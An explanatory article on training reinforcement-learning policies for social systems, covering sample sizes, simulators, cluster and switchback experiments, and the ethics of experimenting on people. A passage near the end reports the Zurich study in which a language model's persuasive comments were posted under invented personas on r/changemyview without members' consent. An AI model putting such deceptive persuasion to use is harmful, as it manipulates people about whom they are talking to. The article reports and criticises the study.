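# Training policies for social systems in simulation: the cost of trials on real people and the limits of simulated ones

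## Learning a policy by trying it on people

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program takes an action, receives a number that measures how good the result was, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring higher numbers. The method's best-known successes are in games, but it can also set prices, rank posts, allocate aid or advise patients. These settings are social systems, meaning that their outcomes depend on how people respond to the program's choices and to one another. Trial and error in a social system takes time and money, and some of the errors harm people. Designers therefore try to do part of the training in a simulator, a computer model that returns an artificial response to any action.

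Most of the difficulties appear in a small example, a language-learning app that can send each user at most one reminder a day. The app must decide whether to send a user a reminder, which message to choose from a pool, and at what hour to send it. Companies face this choice on a large scale. *Sustained Impact of Agentic Personalisation in Marketing* (Jeunen, Hanna and Wheeler, 2026) lists Duolingo, LinkedIn, Netflix, Pinterest and Tencent among those that have worked on it.

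### The parts of the problem

The *state* is the information the service has about a user when it decides what to send, such as the hour, how many days in a row the user has done a lesson, and how many reminders the service has sent that week. The *action* is the reminder it sends, or sending nothing. The *reward* is a number that measures the result, which in the example is 1 if the user completes a lesson within two hours and 0 otherwise. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for each state, or a probability for each action. "Send the streak message at seven to anyone who has not practised today" is a policy. A government programme is a policy in this sense only if it contains such a rule.

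HeartSteps, a phone app that encourages people with mildly raised blood pressure to move more, has the same parts. *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that decides five times a day whether to send a suggestion. Its state includes the user's location, the temperature and the steps taken in the previous half hour. Its two actions are sending and not sending. The reward is the logarithm of the user's step count over the next 30 minutes.

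A designer has to choose which outcome to reward, and the choice matters a great deal. Jeunen and colleagues, who work for a company that sells message personalisation, ran a randomised trial of a learned messaging policy on 8.8 million lapsed users of a delivery app. During the first four months, while marketers kept supplying new content, the number of days on which users opened the app from a notification rose by 65.3% compared with the control group. Days with any positive engagement rose by 2.8%, and days with a conversion, the event the business wants, rose by 0.3%. A designer who looked only at opens would consider the policy a great success, even though its conversion results were barely distinguishable from those of the old messages.

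Rewards also arrive at different times, and a *discount factor*, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, fixes how much later ones count. The program tries to maximise

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is today's reward, r₁ tomorrow's, and so on. Suppose a nagging reminder adds 0.10 lessons today but irritates the user enough to take away 0.005 lessons on each of the next 30 days. With γ = 0.9 the discounted loss comes to about 0.04 lessons, so nagging pays. With γ = 0.99 the loss is about 0.13, and it does not. Nothing about the user has changed between the two calculations.

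Data scientists at Facebook found a case of this, described in a blog post on *Analytics at Meta* (2023). Users who received only a few notifications visited the site less at first, but more by the end of a year-long experiment. Stopping early would have led the team to the opposite conclusion. A γ close to 1 gives more weight to such delayed effects, but Liao and colleagues point out that it also makes the program's estimates noisier and its learning slower. As a compromise, their program predicts the reward for only the next half hour and weighs it against an estimate of the harm to later rewards. That estimate depends on a "dosage" score, which the program multiplies by 0.95 at each decision time and raises by 1 if any suggestion has gone out since the previous decision time. At five decisions a day, a suggestion loses half its weight in a little under three days.

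Each reminder sent to a real user, together with the observed response, is one *real step*. A HeartSteps participant supplies at most 450 real steps (five a day for 90 days), which is very few in a field where game-playing programs may need billions.

The service has to use some of its steps for *exploration*, which means trying actions other than the one that currently looks best. Suppose that a morning reminder leads to a lesson 12% of the time and an evening reminder 10% of the time. After a hundred sends of each, the evening reminder may well be ahead by luck. A service that then sent only evening reminders would never collect the data needed to correct the mistake. *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (Akalin and Loutfi, 2021) describes one simple remedy, which is to pick an action at random with some small probability ε and otherwise take the one that looks best so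 far. Both HeartSteps and the delivery app use a subtler method, Thompson sampling. The program keeps a probability distribution for the value of each action, draws one value from each distribution, and takes the action with the highest draw. Actions with little data have wide distributions, so they produce the highest draw fairly often. As evidence comes in, the distributions narrow and the weaker actions are chosen less and less often.

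*Regret* measures what all this costs. It is the total reward lost compared with having used the best policy from the start:

Regret(T) = Σ (expected reward of the best policy at step t − expected reward of the policy in use at step t), summed over t = 1 to T.

On a million reminders, a service that chose between morning and evening by coin toss would lose about 10,000 lessons. A service that had learned which hour worked better but kept ε at 0.1 would still send one reminder in twenty at the wrong hour, and would lose about 1,000 lessons per million reminders for as long as it ran. This is why designers often shrink ε over time, and why theorists, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes, care mainly about how fast regret grows with T. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) cautions that regret only measures performance relative to the comparison policy. If every message in the pool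 is dull, regret can be close to zero even though hardly anybody practises.

*On-policy data* are records of the outcomes of actions that the policy in use would choose. *Off-policy data* are records of the outcomes of actions it would not choose, usually generated by another policy. If the app has always sent its reminders in the evening, its records contain no direct evidence about morning reminders, however many rows they have. The first HeartSteps study avoided this problem by sending a suggestion with a fixed probability of 0.30 at every decision time, so its records covered both sending and not sending. Its successor learns as it runs, but Liao and colleagues keep the probability of sending away from 0 and 1 so that researchers can later use the records to estimate how a different policy would have performed.

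### How people differ from games and robots

The definitions above apply to both chess and reminders, but how much a program can learn from one step changes when it acts on people. A chess program can play the same opening a million times, under fixed rules and from an identical starting position. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2024) attributes the field's achievements largely to this kind of easy, faithful repetition. Robots are harder to train because they wear out and their sensors make errors, but the physics that governs them doesn't change from day to day.

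People respond differently to the same action, so trying it on one user gives weak evidence about the next. Before building its own learning system, the language app Duolingo analysed about 200 million practice reminders sent over 34 days. Duolingo (2020) reports in *Hi, it's Duo* that one message, "Time for [language]", worked very well with learners of Chinese but was usually not the best for learners of English. Comparing messages sent to different types of learner can also mislead. Users with long streaks tend to do their lesson whatever message they get, so a message written for them looks more effective than it is. The company's engineers therefore had to score each message only against others sent to the same type of learner.

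People also remember the messages they have been sent. A message that a user has never seen is more persuasive than one that arrived yesterday. In *A Sleeping, Recovering Bandit Algorithm for Optimizing Recurring Notifications*, Yancey and Settles (2020) give this novelty effect as one reason why standard methods fail at choosing recurring notifications. A standard method finds the best message and sends it repeatedly, which makes it less persuasive. Their algorithm gives recently seen messages lower priority, then restores that priority over time.

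Spacing cures that sort of fatigue but does less to prevent a lasting change in how people respond. In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Google's researchers measured "ads blindness", in which users who have seen poor advertisements become less likely to click on any. Something similar may have happened in the delivery app's trial, although the cause is uncertain. After the marketers stopped supplying new content, the policy's advantage held steady for about four months and then declined, even though the program kept learning. People who understand what a policy rewards may also change their behaviour to suit it.

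People in a trial also influence one another. On the day of the 2012 US presidential election, Facebook showed most of its adult American users a reminder to vote. In *Social influence and political mobilization*, Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017) matched about 15 million users to public voting records and compared those who had been eligible for the messages with a small group who had not. The messages raised turnout by 0.24 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.44. Each close friend who received the main banner raised a person's chance of voting by a further 0.10 points, and people had about five close friends on average. Five times 0.10 is roughly twice 0.24, so the messages moved about two voters through friends for every one they moved directly, or some 180,000 people and 90,000 people nationally. The interval is wide and the totals are rough, but a designer who treated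 each user as a separate experiment would have missed most of the effect. Some of those friends were also in the control group, which makes the message look weaker than it is.

Finally, no one can return a society to its starting state and run it again. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes an experiment that approximated such a rerun. The researchers recruited 14,341 people to a website offering 48 unknown songs and randomly assigned some of them to eight separate "worlds", where visitors could see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Different songs became hits in different worlds, even though all eight had the same songs, starting conditions and kind of visitor. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible,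 and success became less predictable when the site made the download counts more prominent. The researchers suspected that social influence is stronger still outside the laboratory. Similarly, a reminder such as "three of your friends practised today" might catch on in one run of history and fail in another with the same policy and users, but the reminder service will see only one run.

### Two uses of a simulator

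A simulator allows any number of steps, harms nobody and can be restarted at will, which seems to solve all of these problems, but somebody has to build it. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019) listed the lack of a good simulator among the recurring problems of real systems, including those that interact with users. Akalin and Loutfi write that long training tires the users of companion robots, but that replacing those users requires a predictive model of human behaviour and social norms.

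How good the model has to be depends on what it is for. In *The Two Roles of Simulators in RL*, Nan Jiang (2025) distinguishes two purposes that researchers often conflate. In the first, the simulator is a close replica of the real system, and the designer trains a policy in it and then deploys that policy. In the second, the simulator is a rough model on which the designer rehearses the whole procedure of collecting data, learning from them and evaluating the result. The designer then discards the rehearsal policy and runs the procedure on the real system. Jiang calls the replica a "digital twin" (a phrase that others use for a language model imitating one individual) and the rough model a "vibe simulator".

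Jiang came to the distinction through a misunderstanding. He had suggested building a simulator for a project on wireless networks, and his collaborator objected that modelling how the radio beams reflect would be a research project in itself. The collaborator assumed the simulator had to replicate the real network, while Jiang wanted one to practise on.

Suppose the designer of the reminder service wants a replica, and the simulator puts the success rate of evening reminders at 13% when it is really 10%. It correctly puts morning reminders at 12%. The program will reliably learn to send every reminder in the evening, because it can practise on as many simulated steps as it needs, and the app will lose two lessons for every hundred reminders compared with sending them in the morning. A replica's errors must therefore be smaller than the differences between the actions it compares. This must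 hold in every state the policy will bring about, including states that are rare in the records, such as a user who has had a reminder every day for a year. The replica must also model fatigue correctly, and influence between friends if the messages mention friends.

A rehearsal needs none of those percentages to be true. The designer can make them up, giving mornings the higher number, and check whether the learning program discovers this from as many reminders as the real service could send. The designer can then reverse the numbers and check that the program finds the evening instead. The rough model must reproduce what makes the task difficult: the amount of noise, the delay before a response, the users who delete the app, and the limit of one message a day. Jiang stresses that a rehearsal is worthless without the real system's constraints, whereas a replica is meant to escape them. Even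 a good rehearsal guarantees nothing, as Jiang concedes, but it can rule out procedures that could never have worked.

HeartSteps is an example of the second use. Liao and colleagues built a simulator from the first study, which had followed 37 adults for 42 days, and used it to evaluate their algorithm before the next trial. The algorithm then continued to learn from real participants' responses. Data from the first study also set the algorithm's prior, so the earlier participants influenced the deployed policy even though it was not trained in simulation.

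A later HeartSteps test bed suggests that a rough simulation is not always enough. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025) describes 42 simulated environments, each built from one participant's data, in which researchers compared algorithms that always, never or selectively measure a user's commitment to being active. Always measuring worked best when measuring did no harm, but never measuring came out ahead when it had even a minimal negative effect on the reward. A designer who misjudged that effect could therefore choose the wrong algorithm, even if no policy trained in simulation was ever deployed.

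The designer of any social system therefore needs to know how many training steps with real people a policy would need, how long they would take, and how much they would harm those people. The designer also needs to know how far a simulator can replace those steps, whether it copies recorded behaviour, gives artificial agents rules or interests of their own, or has a language model play the users. Finally, the designer needs to know what can go wrong when a policy that does well in the simulator is used on real people, who differ from the simulated ones, remember, talk to each other and adapt.

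## How many real trials a policy needs

The number of real steps is easiest to work out when the designer has only two options and will give everyone the same one. An online shop, for example, might have an old and a new checkout page. The shop shows each page to a random half of its visitors and compares how many of them buy something, which is known as an A/B test. Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023), in *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing*, give the usual rule for its size:

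n per group ≈ 16 × variance / effect²

The variance measures how much the outcome differs from one person to the next, and the effect is the smallest difference between the two groups that the shop wants to detect. By convention, the test should have only a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists, and an 80% chance of finding a difference of the chosen size if it does exist. Those percentages correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 on the normal curve, and 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² is about 15.7, which rounds to the 16 in the formula.

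Suppose that 10% of visitors buy something and the new page would raise this to 10.2%. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome is p(1 − p), which here is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The effect is 0.002, so the shop needs 16 × 0.09 / 0.002² = 360,000 people in each group. With 10,000 visitors a day, it would take 72 days to detect this 2% rise in sales. Trials that shift people towards the better option as results come in can need fewer people, but the rule is a good first estimate.

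Larger effects need far fewer users to detect, because the rule divides by the square of the effect. In the earlier example, morning reminders led to a lesson 12% of the time and evening reminders 10%. That difference is ten times as large as the shop's, and detecting it takes about 3,900 users per group. *Monte Carlo Power Analysis for Small-System A/B Trials* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a newsletter, using simulated readers. Detecting an odds ratio of 1.5, which means that the odds of a reader engaging rise by half, takes 300 to 400 users per group, while an odds ratio of 1.3 takes 750 to 800. A small service can therefore run useful experiments only on changes that have large effects.

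The rule also assumes independent observations, but ten visits by one person carry less information than one visit by each of ten people. Zhou and colleagues at Apple describe a test that would take one week with a tenth of the traffic, according to the standard calculation. After they allowed for the similarity between visits by the same user, it needed four weeks.

### Many situations and delayed effects

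A reminder service has more than two messages, and the best one may depend on the user. Ten yes-or-no facts about a user produce 1,024 possible states, so with ten messages the service has about 10,000 state-action pairs to learn about. Each message also affects the states that follow, so the service has to learn the later effects of its messages as well as the immediate responses.

For a problem with a finite list of states, theorists know how the required number of steps grows. Leaving out a constant and a logarithm, it is

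S × A / ((1 − γ)³ × ε²)

S is the number of states, A the number of actions and γ the discount factor. Each reward lies between 0 and 1, so the discounted total can't exceed 1/(1 − γ). ε is the largest shortfall from the best policy's discounted total that the designer will accept from any starting state.

With 1,000 states, 10 actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the numerator is 10,000 and the denominator is 0.001, which gives ten million steps. That is enough to try every action in every state 1,000 times. The discounted total can be at most 10, so the designer accepts a loss of up to a tenth of the maximum. A HeartSteps participant supplies at most 450 steps over 90 days, so a trial of that kind would need more than 22,000 participants.

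S and A appear because every pair needs its own trials, and ε is squared for the same reason that the effect is squared in the A/B rule. The cube is H³, where H = 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of future steps that matter. If the program misjudges what an action leads to, it can repeat the mistake at about H steps, so the error in the total reward is about H times the error at one step. The number of trials grows with the square of that error, which gives H². The third H comes from chance. The total reward over a run has a variance of at most about H², spread over about H steps, so each step contributes about H.

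Looking further ahead therefore takes many more steps. With γ = 0.99, H rises from 10 to 100, and keeping ε at 1 would take ten billion steps. Part of this increase arises because the maximum total also rises to 100, which makes ε = 1 a much stricter demand. If the designer still accepts a loss of a tenth of the maximum, the count is 100 million, ten times the original figure.

These figures are a rough guide to how the count changes when a designer adds states or looks further ahead, but none of them is a forecast. Zurek and Chen (2026) proved in *Bellman Residual Bracketing* that a simple method needs at most a fixed multiple of the expression behind them, including its logarithm. That multiple is large. If the designer accepts a 5% chance of failure, the guarantee for the worked case requires about 200 billion steps, roughly 20,000 times the ten million. The bound is also for the hardest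 problem of a given size, and an actual service may face a much easier one.

### What the bound assumes

Zurek and Chen's result applies when the designer can ask for a trial of any action in any state, as often as needed. Theorists call a source of such trials a generative model, or a simulator. With real users, the service can't choose the state in which a trial starts. To learn how someone responds after a year of daily reminders, it has to send that person reminders for a year.

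*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this case from online learning, in which the program's actions determine which states it sees next. The program then has to use steps to reach informative states as well as to try actions there. According to *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023), earlier online methods became efficient only after a very large initial sample, often larger than a practical project could collect. The method in that paper achieves the best possible rate from the beginning.

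The proof also requires each action in a given state to lead to each next state with a fixed probability, so the state has to include everything that affects the response. An app can easily record a user's streak and the hour of the day, but it can't easily record a conversation with a friend about how annoying the app has become.

In another respect, the bound is too pessimistic, because it treats all states as unrelated. Users with a 12-day streak probably respond much like users with a 13-day streak, so a program can learn about both groups at once. Jin (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, analysed problems in which rewards and transitions are linear in d features of the state and action. Leaving out logarithms, regret over T steps then grows as √(d³H³T), where H is the length of an episode, and this rate does not include the number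 of states or actions. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester similarly say in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* that a program can learn about millions of related actions more easily than about a couple of hundred unrelated ones.

This saving depends on the assumed structure being correct. A model that gave each message a single effect across all languages would need less data, but even with unlimited data it would give wrong estimates for messages like the Duolingo one that worked better for learners of Chinese than for learners of English.

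### Progress since 2020

*Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019) listed nine practical obstacles, with learning from limited samples second. Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues moved it to first in a longer version, *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020), and also measured the problem. They ran two of the leading algorithms of the time on four simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole and making a humanoid walk, for 30,000 episodes each. One algorithm lost less reward than the other on every task before its performance settled. If one person's 90 days in HeartSteps counted as an episode, 30,000 episodes would require 30,000 people.

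Theory has improved a great deal, although much of the improvement in the main formula is older than these lists. *Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2020) compares earlier results. A 1999 guarantee had 1/(1 − γ) to the seventh power, which would require 100 billion steps in the worked case. *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Azar and Munos, 2012) already had the cube, though for estimating the value of actions rather than finding a policy. Later guarantees for policies also had the cube, but the best of them held only above a minimum sample of about S × A/(1 − γ)², or a million steps in the worked case. Li and colleagues lowered that minimum to about S × A/(1 − γ), or 100,000 steps. Zurek and Chen have since removed the extra logarithmic factors and proved a matching lower limit for designs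 that fix the number of trials in advance.

The lower limit matters more to a designer of social systems. On the hardest problems, no general-purpose algorithm can improve on the formula by more than a constant factor, so any large reduction in trials has to come from prior knowledge of the problem. That knowledge might be a structure like Jin's, past records or a simulator.

Chen and colleagues report that model-based methods reach the theoretical limit with a generative model, in online learning and with fixed records, while many classical methods without a model fall short of it in some cases. A model-based method counts how often each state followed each action, treats those frequencies as the true probabilities, and calculates the best policy for the resulting model. In effect, it builds a simulator from real steps, and that simulator can be surprisingly crude. In the worked case it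 has 1,000 × 1,000 × 10 = ten million probabilities to estimate, so ten million steps provide one observation for each. Most of the estimates will be poor, but the policy depends on averages over many of them, and those averages can be accurate enough.

### Why real steps are scarcer than the formulas suggest

A large service could collect ten million steps in a day, but many outcomes take much longer to appear. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues note that decisions in healthcare or advertising can be months apart, and that it may take weeks to learn whether a user liked a recommended item. Adding participants produces more steps but doesn't make outcomes arrive sooner. If each outcome takes three months, the program can use results to revise its policy only four times a year, whether it has a thousand participants or a million. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*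 (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) still gives clinical trials and online advertising as examples of settings where data are expensive, slow or risky to collect.

A longer test does not always give a more precise answer. *Flexible Online Repeated Measures Experiment* (2015) points out that for some online measures the variance stops falling after about two weeks.

A more serious shortage arises when people affect one another, as Facebook's voters did. Suppose Airbnb raises its fee on one flat and lowers it on the flat next door. A guest who would have booked the first flat books the second instead, and the test records one booking lost and another gained. If Airbnb raised the fee on both flats, the guest would have no cheaper flat next door to switch to and might well book the first one anyway. The test therefore exaggerates how many bookings a general fee rise would lose.

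Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments*, measured the exaggeration by running two kinds of experiment on 4.6 million Airbnb listings. They grouped the listings into clusters that guests tended to view in the same search. In a quarter of the clusters, they assigned higher or lower fees to each listing separately. In the rest, they gave every listing in a cluster the same treatment, so that close substitutes had similar fees. Comparing the two, they estimated that interference accounted for 32.6% of the effect in the listing-by-listing test, plus or minus 12.9 percentage points. Some interference probably remained in the clustered test, because guests also compare listings from different clusters.

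### Randomising groups of people

Cluster experiments deal with interference at the cost of sample size. People in the same town or school tend to resemble one another, so each additional person from a cluster contributes less new information. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give the standard correction, which is to multiply the ordinary sample size by

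1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of people in a cluster and ρ, the intracluster correlation, is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between clusters rather than within them. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* puts ρ at 0.01 to 0.10 for clinical sites and teaching programmes.

Suppose the online shop has to randomise whole towns, each with 1,000 customers, and ρ is only 0.01. The multiplier is 1 + 999 × 0.01, or about 11, so the shop needs nearly four million people per group instead of 360,000, in almost 4,000 towns. Larger towns would hardly help, because the shop needs at least 360,000 × 0.01 = 3,600 towns per group however many customers each town has. Few countries have that many towns, let alone that many that do not trade with one another.

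Even Airbnb had too few clusters in another experiment, which tested a new version of its price suggestions. Holtz and colleagues again had about 4.6 million listings. Their best estimate was that interference accounted for 54% of the apparent effect, but the experiment was too imprecise to show that there was any interference. Many hosts ignored the suggestions, which diluted the effect and made it harder to measure.

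### Switching the whole system

A market in which everybody affects everybody else has no separate clusters to randomise. Researchers can instead run a switchback experiment, in which they pick a policy at random for each block of time and apply it to the whole market. Hu and Wager (2022), in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, trace the idea to studies from around 1940 in which researchers alternated the diets of dairy cows and measured their milk. Ride-hailing and delivery companies now use switchback experiments to test prices and the rules that match drivers to customers.

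Assigning a policy to whole blocks of requests again reduces the number of independent observations. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (Liu and Zhong, 2026) gives the example of a ride-hailing company that compares fares of $2.00 and $2.20 a mile over 20,000 requests. If the company chooses the fare separately for each block of 1,000 requests, it has 20,000 outcomes but only 20 independent assignments.

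Shorter blocks would provide more assignments, but they worsen carryover, in which each block inherits the drivers' positions from the one before. Hu and Wager consider a company comparing two dispatch rules, one that sends the nearest driver and a cleverer one that keeps drivers where demand will soon be high. Just after a switch, the nearest-driver rule benefits from the good positions the cleverer rule left, while the cleverer rule starts with badly placed drivers. The experiment therefore understates how much better the cleverer rule is.

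In their analysis, carryover makes a standard switchback's error shrink at a rate of T^(−1/3) instead of T^(−1/2), where T is the length of the experiment. To halve the error, the company must run the experiment eight times as long rather than four. Discarding the data from a "burn-in" period after every switch brings the rate back nearly to T^(−1/2), although the company still pays for those periods. It also has to know roughly how long carryover lasts. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) proposes a way to estimate this from the data, and Liu and Zhong provide a test of whether earlier assignments still affect outcomes after a chosen interval. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) shows that a company operating in several separate cities can recover some precision by running switchbacks in all of them at once.

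This works only if the effects of earlier actions wear off. Drivers finish their trips and spread out again within hours, but a user who has deleted a language app does not come back when the reminder policy changes. Hu and Wager's results explicitly exclude systems in which the effects of early actions persist or build up.

A national tax policy is even harder to test, because a government has only one economy. It could vary some taxes by region, but workers, goods and firms cross regional borders. It could switch between two tax rates at random, but with one draw a year it would need 20 years to collect as many assignments as the ride-hailing company in the example. People would also respond before each change, for instance by buying a car before an announced rise in sales tax. This would break a condition of Liu and Zhong's main test, which requires that future assignments have no effect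 on present behaviour.

The population also changes over such periods. Hu and Wager point out that an experiment run in December measures a policy's effect under that December's holidays and weather, and that applying the result to July requires further assumptions. A longer experiment covers more seasons, but by the time it ends, its earliest data may describe habits that people no longer have, and the formulas give old and new steps equal weight.

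Finally, trials on people need permission. They may require consent or an ethical review, and companies have their own conditions. According to *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, the owners of a working system usually demand a minimum level of performance before they let a learned policy run on it. A program that picks its early actions at random would rarely reach that level, so the designer needs another source of data for the first policy.

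## Harm, consent and law in experiments on people

A program that explores gives some people an action it currently rates below another. With reminders, the usual harm is a missed lesson, but with medical advice it can be an injury. Suppose a program can recommend either of two drugs, one of which causes a serious complication in 2% of patients and the other in 3%. By the rule for A/B tests, detecting the difference takes about 3,900 patients on each drug. The patients on the worse drug will have about 39 more complications than they would have had on the better one. If a million later patients take the better drug instead of the worse, they will avoid 10,000 complications.

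The trial's total benefits far outweigh its harms, but the patients with the 39 extra complications gain little from it. Regret, the usual measure of losses from exploration, doesn't reflect this because it adds up losses over everybody. It is the same whether a thousand users miss one lesson each or one user misses a thousand. A program that minimises regret will also cause an early loss if that leads to a larger gain later, even when the early loss is permanent.

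*Exploring or Exploiting?* (Bird, Barocas and colleagues, 2016) applies three principles of research ethics to programs that run experiments on their own. Respect for persons means protecting users' autonomy, beneficence means keeping their risk low, and justice means distributing that risk fairly. In an ordinary trial, researchers set the treatments, the number of participants and the stopping point in advance, so a review board can examine the plan. A learning program chooses its trials as it runs and may never stop exploring, so nobody can tell the board beforehand who will receive which treatment. Bird and colleagues consider the problem urgent because such programs are entering transport and healthcare, on which large populations depend.

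Fair distribution is hard because a test needs about as many people in a small group as in a large one. The test of morning against evening reminders, for example, needs about 3,900 users at each hour. During the test, 0.4% of learners get the worse hour in a language with a million learners, compared with 39% in a language with 10,000, where far fewer people benefit afterwards. Skipping the test in the smaller language also has a drawback, because its learners then get whatever suits learners of the larger one, and Duolingo's experience with Chinese and English suggests that this may be the wrong message for them.

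*The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* treats exploration as a burden placed on present users for the benefit of future ones, and shows that the presence of one group can also make a program serve another group worse. Under its assumptions, differences between users supply much of the information that exploration would otherwise provide, so a program that always takes the action that looks best can learn nearly as well as one that explores.

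Sometimes the people who bear the risk have little power to refuse it. *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, gives the example of experiments with biometric and payment systems in refugee camps.

### Facebook's emotional contagion experiment

For one week in January 2012, Facebook withheld some emotional posts from the News Feeds of 689,003 English-language users. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) wanted to know whether the emotions people see in their friends' posts affect what they write. One group saw fewer positive posts and another saw fewer negative ones. Each time a feed loaded, every post with at least one word of the relevant kind had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, depending on the user's ID. The posts remained visible on the friends' own pages. Each group had its own control group, whose feeds lost a similar share of posts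 at random.

When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. When people saw fewer negative posts, the share of negative words fell by 0.07 points and the share of positive words rose by 0.06 points. These effects are tiny, since participants wrote about 200 words each that week and removing positive posts therefore led to roughly one extra negative word for every 13 people.

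Even with an average that small, a few people could have taken the change badly. Software counted the words and no researcher read the posts, which protected users' privacy but meant that nobody would have noticed a user in distress.

Facebook did not ask the participants for permission. The paper argued that they had given informed consent by accepting the company's Data Use Policy when they opened their accounts. After it appeared in June 2014, critics asked whether agreeing to general terms amounts to consent to a particular experiment, and why users could not opt out. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, published the following month, the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, defended the decision to publish but warned that Facebook might not have fully respected the principles of consent and opting out.

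### AI comments on r/changemyview

A decade later, researchers at the University of Zurich set out to measure whether a language model could change people's minds on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with 3.8 million members where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. According to Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, they checked the model's replies by hand and posted them from dozens of accounts between November 2024 and March 2025. The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* reports more than 1,700 comments. Some were written as if by invented people; 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* lists a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

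The forum's rules prohibited AI-generated comments. The researchers told the moderators about the study only after running it (Ho, 2025), and the moderators told the members in April 2025. The moderators called the study "psychological manipulation", according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*. In an email quoted in eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*, the researchers apologised for breaking the rules but said the subject was important enough to justify it. Reddit called the study "improper and highly unethical" and made formal legal demands. The university stood by its approval of the project, although the principal investigator received a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

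The Zurich study is harder to defend than Facebook's. Facebook's program already chose which posts each user saw, and the experiment changed that selection for a week. The Zurich researchers introduced something the forum had explicitly banned, and deceived members about whom they were talking to. Someone replying to a supposed assault survivor may disclose things they would never tell a program.

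The researchers could have recruited volunteers and warned them that some commenters would be programs. The volunteers would probably have read the comments more suspiciously, so the study would have measured something slightly different. Many experiments on people involve this trade-off between informed consent and natural behavior. The importance of the research question doesn't decide which should take priority, because almost any researcher can claim that their question is important.

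### Untested policies as experiments

Defenders of trials reply that organisations impose untested policies on people all the time. A company that changes its ranking program for every user at once also exposes them to unknown effects, and without a control group it may never find out what those effects were. In the drug example, a health service that guessed between the two drugs would have an even chance of giving a million patients the worse one. The expected result is 5,000 extra complications, compared with 39 in the trial. In *Objecting to Experiments that Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments*, a set of slides for clinical researchers, Meyer (2019) argues that health systems, businesses, schools and governments often have an ethical obligation to experiment, because they control whether anyone can learn what their policies do.

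This is a strong argument when the organisation would have adopted one of the options anyway. It is much weaker for the Zurich study, because without the experiment the members would not have received those comments at all. If an untested policy is an experiment, it also follows that the people subject to it have some claim to the protections of research participants, which the argument's defenders may not want. A police force that brings in an unproven surveillance program, for instance, would owe the residents an explanation and a way to object.

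Many people accept an untested policy but object to the trial that would test it. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) found this in 16 studies with 5,873 participants, reported in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*. In one scenario, a hospital director who wants doctors to follow a safety checklist could print it on every doctor's badge, post it in every treatment room, or randomly assign patients to one arrangement or the other to see which works better. Participants tended to rate the random trial as less appropriate than using either arrangement for everybody.

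Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, dispute the analysis. Their research suggests that people dislike an experiment no more than they dislike the worst policy in it, but average ratings can conceal this. Suppose half of the participants rate policy A at 5 out of 5 and policy B at 1, while the other half do the reverse. Both policies average 3. If everyone rates the trial at 1 because it includes the policy they dislike, it looks far less acceptable than either policy, even though nobody objects to randomisation itself. When Dietvorst and colleagues corrected for this in seven of the nine original scenarios, the aversion to experiments disappeared.

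The original team responded with five new studies in which each participant rated both policies and the trial. *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* (Heck, Chabris and colleagues, 2020) reports that people often disapproved of the trial even though they approved of both policies. This answers the criticism, because averaging across people can't explain a contradiction within one person's ratings. The effect therefore seems to be real, but the dispute shows that some of the apparent dislike of experiments was dislike of a particular policy. All of this evidence comes from reactions to short written scenarios.

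The finding creates an incentive for companies to impose a change quietly on everybody instead of announcing a trial of it. They may get fewer complaints that way, but they would learn less.

### The gap in American rules

Modern research ethics grew out of abuses, including Nazi medical experiments and the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service observed Black men with syphilis for four decades without treating them. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 and the Belmont Report of 1979 were responses to these abuses. Under the Common Rule, the main US regulation, researchers normally obtain informed consent and let people opt out, and a review board examines a study before it starts. The rule covers research that federal agencies conduct or fund, and many universities apply similar standards to their other research.

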